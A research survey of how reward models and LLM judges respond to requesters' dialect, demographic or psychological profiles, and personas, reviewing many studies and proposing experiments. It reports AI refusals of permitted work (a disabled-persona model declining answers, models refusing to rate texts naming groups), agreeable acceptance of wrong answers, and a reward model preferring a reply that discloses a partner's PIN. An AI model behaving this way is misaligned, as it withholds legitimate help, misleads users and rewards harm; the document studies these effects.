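Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether 17 reward models work less well for people who write in African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English. They took 1,843 questions from RewardBench, a benchmark with a better and a worse answer to each question, and used rules to translate the questions and answers into the dialect.

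All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation from mainstream English into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal if the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave out "1234" if it was in African American Language.

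A fall in accuracy means a reward model ranks some pairs of answers differently. But the answers changed dialect along with the questions, so the drop could come from how the reward models score dialect in the answers. It might be smaller if only the requester used dialect.

The researchers also asked whether reward models favour answers in the requester's own dialect. The models favoured mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. If matching someone's dialect counts as tailoring, the models didn't reward it enough to rank the matching answer first for those prompts. They could still give some credit for matching without changing the ranking. For example, a reward model might prefer the mainstream English answer by 2 points when the requester writes in mainstream English, but by only 1 point when the requester writes in African American Language.

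The direction of the bias also depended on the texts. When Mire and colleagues compared the raw scores of the RewardBench answers, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher than the rule-based translations into African American Language. When the models scored paired texts that people had written, mostly tweets, with no prompt, 11 of the 17 gave the higher average score to African American Language, although some of the differences were tiny. The translations may have sounded odd, which could explain part of the contrast. In an earlier evaluation of one set of translation rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of the translated texts at only 3 out of 5.

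*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a later study, found similar instability. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated word fragments found only in African American Vernacular English than to those found only in standard American English. In full reasoning problems, however, the dialect can lower the score, depending on the task and the reward model.

### Psychological profiles instead of groups

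The experiment by Harry and colleagues comes closer to the case of a grader that sees a written profile of the requester, though its profiles are psychological, not demographic. GPT-4o answered 127 questions without seeing any profile, 77 from opinion surveys and 50 about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each of six profiles.

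The results are in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Positive numbers mean the same answers scored higher with the profile than without it.

| Reward model | Range over all six profiles | Driven user | Distressed user | Self-actualized user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.31 to +0.77 | +0.31 | +0.76 | +0.77 |
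| Skywork | −1.12 to −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.12 | −1.09 |
| DeBERTa | −1.16 to −0.89 | −1.11 | −1.08 | −0.91 |

Harry and colleagues emphasize that ArmoRM scores an answer higher when the user is distressed, while Skywork scores it lower. They warn that developers who train on either model's scores will unintentionally prioritize or neglect vulnerable users, depending on the model.

The table suggests a simpler reading, that most of the disagreement between the graders is about whether the prompt contains a profile at all. Every profile raises the score from ArmoRM and lowers the scores from the other two. For Skywork, the distressed user's result is only 0.10 below the driven user's, while both are more than 1 below the score without a profile. ArmoRM's scores vary more between users, with a difference of 0.45 between distressed and driven, but the self-actualized user does as well as the distressed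 one.

The profiles may also have changed what counted as a good answer. Each is a long card that lists personality scores, values and attitudes to risk, then gives guidance on emotional expression, communication style and advice about decisions. GPT-4o wrote the answers without the card. A grader could reasonably give a lower score to an answer that doesn't follow the card's guidance, which might explain some of the penalty from DeBERTa and Skywork, but it wouldn't explain why ArmoRM gives higher scores.

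Above all, each question had only one answer, so the scores can't show whether a profile changes the ranking of answers. To test the warning, researchers would have to score at least two answers to each question, such as one that reassures the user and one that goes straight to the advice. If the distressed profile raised the reassuring answer's score relative to the other answer's with ArmoRM but lowered it with Skywork, training on the two models' scores would teach different behaviour.

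### Age, education, nationality and politics

There seems to be no published swap test that varies the requester's age, education, nationality or politics. The nearest experiment on reward models is in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which gave older reward models survey questions together with statements about a person. The statements covered 12 traits, including age, education, US citizenship and political views. One version of the prompt read "My current age is", followed by an age group. Another told the model to answer as if it held certain political views.

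The reward models scored each possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with how members of the group had answered. Most of the models matched a group's answers better without a statement that the person belonged to it, such as that they were over 65, which suggests they didn't make good use of the statements. The statements had very small effects on the match, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

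This is weak evidence that those reward models would ignore the same facts about a requester, because the answers were opinions the person might hold, not advice for them to use. The average match can also stay almost the same while the scores of individual answers rise and fall.

In a second experiment, Elle added statements about income, ethnicity, religion or gender before giving five of the reward models a choice between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In one item, the context describes a man as an Arab, and the possible continuations call him a pacifist or probably a terrorist. The direction of the effect again depended on the model. The statements made two models more likely to reward the stereotyped sentence and one less likely, and had little effect on the other two.

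*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave LLM judges labels for the age, education and gender of the answer's author, not the requester. Age and education labels changed the judges' verdicts, though their explanations almost never mentioned age. Gender labels had no systematic effect. A judge that favors an answer because its author has a degree may be treating the degree as evidence of expertise. That doesn't show whether it would choose a simpler answer for a requester without a degree.

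The Skywork design could be extended to these attributes. For age, researchers would write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the requester is a "24-year-old" or a "61-year-old", and collect several answers to each prompt. But fewer pairs would count as invariant than for race, because age matters in many medical questions and nationality affects advice about visas and taxes.

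## Judges choosing between tailored and generic answers

Several research teams have given judges information about the requester to see whether it helps them choose the answer that suits that person better. The results support showing judges facts relevant to the question. They also suggest that some LLM judges reward answers that look personal, whether or not those answers are more useful.

### What context changes in a comparison

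Malaviya and colleagues began with 3,580 questions from five collections that developers use to compare models. They kept the 1,881 that three language models all considered too vague to answer well. The same models then wrote about nine follow-up questions, with possible answers, for each one. When someone wants help with their first pumpkin pie, for example, the follow-ups cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available.

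The researchers compared three settings. In the standard setting, neither the answering models nor the judges saw the follow-up information. In the "implicit context discovery" setting, the models still wrote default answers, but the judges saw the information. In the "adaptive" setting, both saw it, so the models could tailor their answers. For each of three pairs of models, three people judged answers to 100 questions in every setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five LLM judges compared the same pairs of models.

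Agreement here means the percentage of judgments that match the majority, so if two of three people prefer the same answer, agreement is about 67%. Context raised agreement among the LLM judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points, and all the gains were statistically significant. Among people, it raised agreement by about 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six gains was significant. People who saw the context also had to check whether each answer met each condition before choosing, so part of their gain may come from doing those checks.

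Greater agreement doesn't prove better judgment. If five LLM judges share a stereotype about older people, telling them the requester is 61 could make them agree more.

When judges saw context, they also cited surface features such as style, tone or length less often as reasons for their choices, by 5 to 7 points. Some of this drop comes from how the researchers classified the reasons. They counted "follows the context" as a reason about content, and judges could hardly give that reason without context.

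Context reversed some model rankings. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the majority preferred each model, leaving out ties.

| Models compared | Judges | Default answers, no context | Default answers, judges see context | Tailored answers, judges see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
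| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The models wrote default answers in both of the first two columns of results, so comparing those columns shows the effect of giving the judge the context. People preferred the same model in all three pairs whether or not they saw the context. Their preferences reversed in two pairs when the models also tailored their answers. The LLM judges changed their preferences in all three pairs once they saw the context, although Claude's initial lead over Llama was only 0.3 points.

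LLM judges seem to react more strongly than people to the same information. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check explicitly whether each answer meets the stated conditions, which magnifies small differences. People are more likely to call a tie when both answers meet the conditions well enough. With tailored answers, people called ties on 14% to 20% of questions, and LLM judges on fewer than 1%.

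These results are a good reason to give judges facts such as "gluten-free" or "under an hour", but they are less informative about demographic labels. The follow-up questions could cover age group or gender, but judges saw about nine answers to them at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one attribute.

### The same advice for people at different risk

Knowing the requester's circumstances matters most when an answer could hurt them. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about getting in shape for a big event. The answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit, which is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

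GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then wrote profiles of clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health, education, age, gender, religion and ethnicity. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for each client. It was instructed to consider the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards.

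Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

On the judge's scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". A judge without the profile would therefore pass advice that it would rate as risky for the most vulnerable clients if it saw their profiles. This is the strongest result for showing the profile, and it also counts against the rule that an answer should score the same for everyone.

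The profile changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. GPT-5 scored at least as high as Gemini, and Gemini higher than Claude, in both subjects and at every level of vulnerability. Seeing the profiles would not have changed a developer's choice among the three models, but it would have changed a developer's decision about whether a model's advice is safe enough for vulnerable people.

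Because each profile bundles 14 factors, the experiment can't show which of them lowered the scores. The judge may have responded to debt and illness, which bear directly on the advice, or partly to education or ethnicity. Researchers could test the effect of ethnicity by changing only that line of the profile. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's scores against human experts. They consider the direction of the effect more reliable than its size.

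A second experiment tested whether requesters could close the gap by saying more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, collected new answers and had the judge score them while seeing the full profile. For highly vulnerable clients, scores rose from about 3 to almost 4, about a point below the scores the judge gave when it saw no profile.

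One test question, about how to choose between paying off debt and investing, closely resembles the credit-card example. Ten professionals ranked the 14 factors by their relevance to safe advice on the debt questions. The top five were income, debt, savings, family situation and health, ahead of age, gender, religion, ethnicity and education. For the credit-card question, then, a judge could get most of the relevant information from the requester's finances without knowing which groups they belong to.

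### A judge without a profile still assumes a reader

Leaving out the requester's profile doesn't make a judge neutral. When a question is vague, the judge has to assume a reader, who may resemble some groups more than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic (2026)* points out that groups of annotators disagree systematically on subjective questions, so a judge that matches the overall average may match no single group.

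Malaviya and colleagues tested which requesters default answers suit best. They had GPT-4o answer questions without any context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be for different requesters, such as people with low, middle or high incomes. The default answers scored higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

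Human ratings only partly supported these results, and the support was weakest for income. On 25 questions per attribute, they correlated with Gemini's ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The pattern could reflect bias in the answers, in Gemini's judging or in both. If Gemini's ratings reflect a stereotype that poorer people need simpler or cheaper suggestions, it will rate a normal answer as less relevant to them even when they would find it useful.

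Culture can also affect what people count as a fault. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether the AI in short scenarios had shown behaviours such as political bias or implicit stereotyping. The scenarios covered 11 questions of interpretation, including whether a response can stereotype a group through framing alone, without an explicit claim. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of these questions. In scenarios that invoked a stereotype, majorities in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines said the AI was stereotyping, while majorities elsewhere said it was only partly doing so or not at all.

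These country differences are less certain than they look because each country had only five annotators, who often disagreed. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. The researchers also adapted the scenarios to each country, so annotators in different countries didn't judge identical texts.

Ayad and colleagues conclude that LLM judges tend to apply one typical view everywhere and to understate the differences between countries. Their largest numbers aren't a test of this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 out of 10 for political bias in scenarios with no stated culture and 2.7 in scenarios set in particular countries. Because both the scenarios and the model's responses differed, the gap doesn't show that adding a country to the judge's instructions changes its verdict. In a more relevant comparison with human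 labels, the judge they chose, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the majority in the annotators' country 68% of the time.

A judge that ignores culture may penalize an answer by a standard the requester doesn't share. But a judge told that the requester is Nigerian may apply a national average to one person, and that average can fit poorly because people within a country disagree.

### When people don't want the tailoring

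The best evidence against trusting judges who are given a user's profile comes from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026). The researchers used a language model to extract lasting facts about users from real chatbot conversations, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators and five language models then decided whether each fact should affect the answer to a new request, across 3,969 combinations of a fact and a request.

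The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators agreed among themselves, but the models agreed much less with the annotators. More than 60% of the facts each model marked as relevant were rejected by most annotators. One small model treated "the user is creative" as relevant to the answer to a simple factual question, giving the reason that the explanation could connect to creative processes. Training the models on the annotators' decisions reduced such mistakes.

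A judge that finds a use for most facts it sees may also look for ways an answer should reflect the requester's age or gender. The result makes this plausible, but the researchers didn't compare demographic facts with other kinds.

They then tested whether tailoring improved the answers. The five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators compared each one with a generic answer on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference, and rated 54.6% of the tailored answers as no better. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above 3 on average, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it.

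All five models, acting as judges, rated the tailored answers higher than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the annotators' ratings, but the correlation between annotators was only 0.325, so people also found these comparisons difficult. The consistently higher ratings are better evidence of a problem with the judges than the low correlation, because random disagreement wouldn't push all five in the same direction.

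The annotators also judged the answers on behalf of users they didn't know. Those users, whose conversations supplied the facts, never saw the answers, and some might have liked tailoring that the annotators found pointless. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally judge the answers.

The profile itself can also be wrong, in which case a judge will reward answers tailored to false information about the user. When the researchers examined 1,225 extracted facts that annotators had doubts about, over half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Some others came from treating the content of a task as information about the user. For example, one user asked for a fictional cover letter, and "five years of marketing experience" was added to their profile.

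### Credit for looking personal

Zhang and colleagues suspected that LLM judges reward phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning…" even when the rest of the answer is generic. They used GPT-5.4 to identify answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, then compared their ratings with those of the other answers.

Human annotators' ratings of answers with and without explicit mentions of the requester's profile differed by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Several of the open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run, rated answers with explicit mentions noticeably higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, close to the human result, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Judges can therefore overrate or underrate these answers. A judge that penalizes explicit mentions might mark down "if you have high blood pressure, limit coffee" for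 a requester whose profile lists hypertension, although the mention is useful.

Models that mentioned facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned facts in only 5% of its answers. With only five models, this correlation means that the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random ordering would match at least this well in 5 of 120 cases.

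Self-preference may explain this pattern more simply than a shared preference for mentions. Language models often favour their own answers, so Malaviya and colleagues never let a model judge a pair that included one of its own. If judges in this experiment favoured their own answers, those that often mention facts about the requester would appear to reward mentions. The answers with and without mentions may also have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same answer, with the phrase added to only one.

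Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, came closer to isolating the appearance of personalization. Without giving Qwen3.5-27B any information about a user, they had it answer 100 requests in three ways: normally, in a warm style, and as if it knew the user well. Another language model rated the quality of each answer and how personalized it was. For the personalization ratings, this judge received a random list of traits, a fictional persona or no user information.

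| How the model wrote | Quality | Personalization: judge sees no user information | Personalization: judge sees random traits | Personalization: judge sees a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| In a warm style | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| As if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |

When the judge had no user information, answers that pretended to know the user scored 7 points higher on personalization but lower on quality. When the judge had a persona, the pretence raised the personalization score only from 0.81 to 1.78. The scale nominally ran from 1 to 10, so an average of 0.81 means that the judge sometimes gave scores below 1.

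In the experiment, judges rewarded answers for sounding personal, but a profile helped them notice when an answer didn't fit the user. Warm answers scored higher on personalization in all three conditions. Answer C in the credit-card example adds reassurance to the same advice, so a judge could mistake its tone for attention to the requester. The extra credit for warmth would count as stereotyping only if it were larger for some groups than for others, which the researchers didn't test.

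The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues. Their example facts are mostly interests, skills and habits that someone revealed in conversation. A judge that rewards "given your interest in machine learning" is rewarding visible tailoring. The phrase may be clumsy, but it doesn't assume anything about a group. A judge could reward such phrases and still reject "as a woman, you may prefer a simpler explanation". It could also ignore explicit mentions of the requester's details but prefer an answer that leaves out the figures when the requester is a woman.

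### Can judges tell good tailoring from bad?

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on answers with known errors instead of asking which answer they like. Each of its 403 scenarios has a conversation history, a new request, an answer that uses the history correctly and an answer with one deliberate mistake. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the history appropriately, uses it too little, or uses information that should not apply.

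Judges recognized good tailoring more reliably when they could see the context that justified it. In a test on 50 scenarios, judges with the full history wrongly flagged 12% of the correct answers. This rose to 68% when the researchers removed the parts of the history that justified the tailoring, but barely changed when they removed the same number of unrelated messages. Judges who saw only the request wrongly flagged 21%, so they did better with no history than with one missing the relevant parts.

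A demographic profile could create the same problem. Suppose a requester told the assistant in an earlier conversation that numbers confuse them, so the assistant leaves out the arithmetic. A judge that sees only "woman, 61" doesn't have that information. It might penalize a helpful simplification, or it might correctly accept it but for a bad reason, that it seems suitable for a woman of 61.

Even with the full history, judges missed many errors. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two human annotators each caught 94% of the answers that used the history too little. Kimi K2.5, the best judge with published results, caught 64%. But the annotators caught only 56% of the answers that used information they should have left out. Kimi caught 70% of these, though it also wrongly flagged 26% of the correct answers. Highlighting the relevant messages helped the judges only slightly, so their main difficulty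 seems to be deciding how much a fact should matter, not finding it.

The error closest to stereotyping is "unsupported inference". In one scenario, a parent says money is no concern for a child's birthday party, but the answer suggests cheap options because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. Judges caught between 63% and 91% of such errors when they saw the full history, and about 75% on average even when they saw only the request.

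That result is encouraging, but these errors are easier to spot than many stereotypes. The researchers required each unsupported inference to visibly affect the recommendation, and the Las Vegas answer includes its faulty reasoning. Answer B in the credit-card example leaves out the arithmetic without giving a reason, which makes it more like the answers that omit something the user needed. Judges who saw only the request caught just 32% of those. The inferences also came from the person's own past, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges are equally critical of assumptions about a group.

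Judges do better when they know what the requester needs. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior? (2026)*, the judge, GPT-4.1, received the user's true intent and rated how badly an answer misused stored preferences. Its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But developers rarely know a real user's true intent, and a demographic profile is a poor substitute.

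### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No 2026 study appears to have had a judge compare a stereotyped answer with a neutral one while able to see the requester's profile. The swap test by Demir and colleagues comes closest, but it measured how a reward model scored naturally occurring answers and did not identify which ones contained stereotypes.

Ambilduke and colleagues use a judge to test how a speech model tailors its answers by age. The judge receives a question, reference answers and a description of what children and adults each prefer, then decides which group the model's answer suits. Because this is its only task, it cannot flag tailoring that goes too far.

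Spohn and colleagues instead prevent stereotypes from earning points. Their benchmark randomly assigns a preferred style to each kind of user, so enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another. A model that relies on what such people usually like gains nothing on average. This protects the test from a biased judge but doesn't measure the judge's bias.

The missing experiment could use the credit-card question. A judge would choose between answer A, which includes the arithmetic, and answer B, which leaves it out, once for a man and once for a woman with the same income, debt and education. If the judge chose B more often for the woman, adding "works as an accountant" to both profiles would again help explain why.

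One version of B could open with "As a woman, you may prefer a simpler explanation", or the equivalent for a man, and another with an irrelevant fact from the profile, such as a hobby. If both openings made the judge choose B more often, and by the same amount, the judge would be rewarding any personal mention. If only the gender remark did, or if the judge preferred plain B for women, a stereotype would be the more likely explanation.

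The judge should see both answers together, once in each order. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges gave the correct and the faulty answer the same score in 36% of pairs when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, but they chose the correct one 89% of the time when they saw both side by side. A judge who would choose B in a direct comparison could therefore give both answers the same score when scoring them separately.

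## Judges told to rate as a member of a group

Developers often ask an LLM judge to predict which answer the requester would choose, rather than to decide which answer would serve them best. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave judges a user profile, a question and two answers, and asked for the answer that "the user would most likely prefer".

In the credit-card example, a judge that considers what would serve a 61-year-old woman can work from the interest rate and the years left before she retires. A judge that predicts her choice has to read the answers from her point of view and guess whether she would prefer answer A, which includes the arithmetic, or answer B, which leaves it out. The profile then works much like a persona, an identity that a model adopts on instruction. Some designs make this explicit. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* gives its judges a few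 demographic facts labelled "Your Profile" and has them rate texts as a person who fits those facts. Research on models that adopt personas is therefore relevant to grading, although much of it tests other tasks.

A correct prediction of what someone prefers can still produce a bad grade. The person might prefer answer D, which leaves their credit card debt unpaid, because starting a pension sounds more appealing than paying it off.

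### What a persona does to a model

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions from 24 test sets while playing one of 19 personas, such as "an Asian person" or "a lifelong Republican". The test sets covered subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. One of the three instructions asked for responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", but none of these identities justifies a lower score.

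ChatGPT-3.5, the main model in the study, scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, it declined to answer and cited a supposed limitation. The rest looked like ordinary mistakes. Differences by race and gender were smaller, and the personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person showed no significant overall drop compared with "a human". With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas lowered the score on at least one test set, while 42% showed bias with GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers didn't test age, education or nationality.

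A judge affected this way might check the arithmetic in answer A less accurately. It might also assume the requester couldn't follow the arithmetic, and choose B.

Newer models show less of this pattern. In the workshop paper *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The personas varied by sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only 5 showed a statistically significant difference, and 2 remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to 36. But the instruction was also milder, which may explain some of the improvement. It stated the identity ("You are a female") without asking the model to mirror anyone's abilities.

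Other experiments still find large effects, though they don't point to particular groups. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models an irrelevant name or favourite colour. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Personas with different levels of education had inconsistent or negligible effects. If a favourite colour can lower a model's score, a lower score for "a Hispanic person" is weak evidence that the model holds a stereotype about Hispanic people. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) supports this caution, because small changes to the experiment altered which personas seemed disadvantaged.

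*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks. Demographic personas lowered the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V3, by up to 26.2% in a card game. Personas can therefore still disrupt a model's reasoning, but the evidence that they consistently disadvantage the same groups has weakened. DeepSeek V3 and the models Sorokovikova and colleagues tested date from 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

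### Stereotypes in what a persona writes and rates

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) examined the content of replies rather than their accuracy. Five models played Blake, a character who replies to another character, Alex, in 100 social scenarios. In one, Alex asks Blake, a cautious supervisor, for permission to present a project to senior management. The researchers varied both characters along nine demographic axes, including race, gender, age, nationality and politics. GPT-4o mini compared each reply with one written without demographic details and judged which was more helpful, honest and harmless. Its choices agreed moderately with those of human judges (0.447, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

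An old Blake's replies got the lowest ratings of the three age groups in four of the five models, and a conservative Blake's got the lowest of the three political groups in all five. Tan and Lee examined three replies from an old Blake to a young Alex in which the persona had changed the meaning most. They found patronizing words such as "honey" and "kid", and the judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the neutral reply each time. The judge had no persona, and its instructions listed stereotypes as a fault. An LLM judge can evidently reject crude stereotyping under those conditions, though three selected examples don't show how reliably.

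The identity a model adopted (Blake's) affected the replies more than the identity of the person it addressed (Alex's). If judging works the same way, telling a judge to choose as a 61-year-old woman would affect its verdicts more than telling it that the answer is for a 61-year-old woman. There seems to be no direct comparison of these two instructions.

Sorokovikova and colleagues also tested models as graders, but there the identity belonged to the user, who supplied the answer instead of receiving it. The user stated a sex, proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted the woman's answers more often, even when they were wrong. This bias can harm a woman who needs to know about her mistake. However, a belief that women know less would lead a grader to accept fewer of their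 answers. The researchers suggest that models may be more agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped.

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), six models took on a persona and rated how likely they were to endorse a message on a five-point scale. The persona was either a neutral social media user or one with left-leaning or right-leaning views. The partisan personas made the ratings more polarized, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. A persona can change a model's ratings, but the change may not bring them closer to what members of the group actually think.

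### The argument for expecting stereotypes

Dong and colleagues use the term *persona sparsity* for profiles that lack the facts needed to predict a particular choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, reveals little about what they like to drink. This problem leads to an argument with four premises:

1. A person's group says little about which of two answers they would prefer.
2. A judge that has to predict their preference must choose anyway.
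3. Because the profile doesn't settle the choice, the judge has to rely on something else.
4. The likeliest substitute is what the judge has learned about the group, including stereotypes.

The last premise is the most doubtful. The judge could ignore the profile, report that it is uncertain, or react to the profile arbitrarily, as models do with favourite colours.

### How much a profile predicts

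Dong and colleagues tested the judges on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers and gave details such as their age, sex, religion and education. Given a person's profile, GPT-4 picked the answer that person had preferred in 72.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Without the profile, accuracy was still 68.5%, probably because people often agree about which answer is better. The profile therefore added only about 4 points, compared with 6 on questions from US opinion surveys, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 63.5%.

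For 300 of the survey items, three people saw the same profile as GPT-4 and guessed how the person it described had answered. Their majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the main limit on accuracy was the information in the profile, not the model's ability to use it.

For P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues used a subset of PRISM, which they chose because it was difficult and depended more on personal taste. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by two sizes of the same model.

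| Information about the user | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Demographics | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Earlier choices | 56.2 | 57.1 |

Demographics raised accuracy by one point or less, about the margin of error, while the user's earlier choices raised it by 3 to 4 points. The stronger model o3 showed a similar pattern on a sample of PRISM. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.3% with demographics and to 64.2% with the user's own description of how the AI should respond.

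These results support the first premise for the average comparison of two AI answers. Some labels probably matter more on some topics than on others. For example, political views are likely to predict which answer someone prefers better on immigration than on credit cards.

### Predicting one person instead of a group

A developer could replace the demographic profile with examples of the person's own judgments. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersonaJudge* with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 choices about which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators then explained their choices. Four models predicted a person's choice on a new pair from one to eight of that person's earlier choices, with or without the explanations.

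The best setup, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the annotator's choices and the reasons for them, raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness compared with a judge that had no examples. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so the judge was learning something about the individual. Adding records of how the person had used the interface, such as clicks and time spent, lowered accuracy.

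Even so, the predictions were no better than always guessing the option that the person had chosen most often. On harmlessness, the most common choice overall was "neutral", at 44%. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict. Personal examples helped most when someone disagreed with the majority. In those cases, PersonaJudge matched the person's choice about 36% of the time, while a prediction based on the majority was always wrong.

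The experiment shows how hard the task is even with good evidence about one person, and a judge that sees only "woman, 61" has much less evidence. It didn't include demographic profiles, so it can't show how much worse judges would have done with them.

### Whether the judge admits that it doesn't know

A judge could avoid stereotyping by reporting when the profile contains too little information to make the choice. Dong and colleagues asked their judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. On PRISM, GPT-4 was highly certain about only 120 of 991 choices. It chose correctly in 91% of these cases and 70% of the others. When the profile contained only the person's location, ethnicity or education, GPT-4 was never highly certain.

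GPT-4's certainty ratings therefore indicated when it had too little information, but weaker models' ratings didn't do so reliably. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B gave high certainty ratings to roughly three-quarters of their choices on PRISM, but only 67% and 75% of those choices, respectively, were correct. The judges rarely declared a tie when Dong and colleagues allowed them to. Low certainty ratings make a difference only if the developer discards those choices or gives them less weight.

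GPT-4 also picked the preferred answer less often when the profile contained a single attribute. It did so 60% of the time with only the person's education and 59% with only their location, compared with 68.5% without any profile. The paper attributes this last figure to another model, Command R+, although the scores beside it are GPT-4's. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because Command R+ did even worse with one attribute, at 51% to 53%.

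If the judges had fallen back on their default view, their accuracy should have stayed near 68.5%. Instead, they seem to have set aside a fairly good sense of which answer people prefer and followed an attribute that was a poor guide. This didn't happen on the survey questions, where GPT-4's accuracy was about 58% both with a single attribute and with no profile. Accuracy alone can't show what the judges relied on, so researchers also have to compare the direction of a judge's ratings with the ratings of real members of the group.

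### Which way a group label moves the ratings

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked nine models how offensive or polite "a White person", for example, would find a text, and compared the predictions with the ratings of real people. When the question named no group, the models' ratings were closer to those of White people than to those of Black or Asian people.

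Naming the group in the prompt didn't reliably fix this. It helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Asian and Black people found a text, but made no difference to GPT-4's predictions for Black people. Both models got worse at predicting how polite Black people found a text. Sun and colleagues also found that some models often refused to rate texts, especially when the prompt mentioned a group such as Black people.

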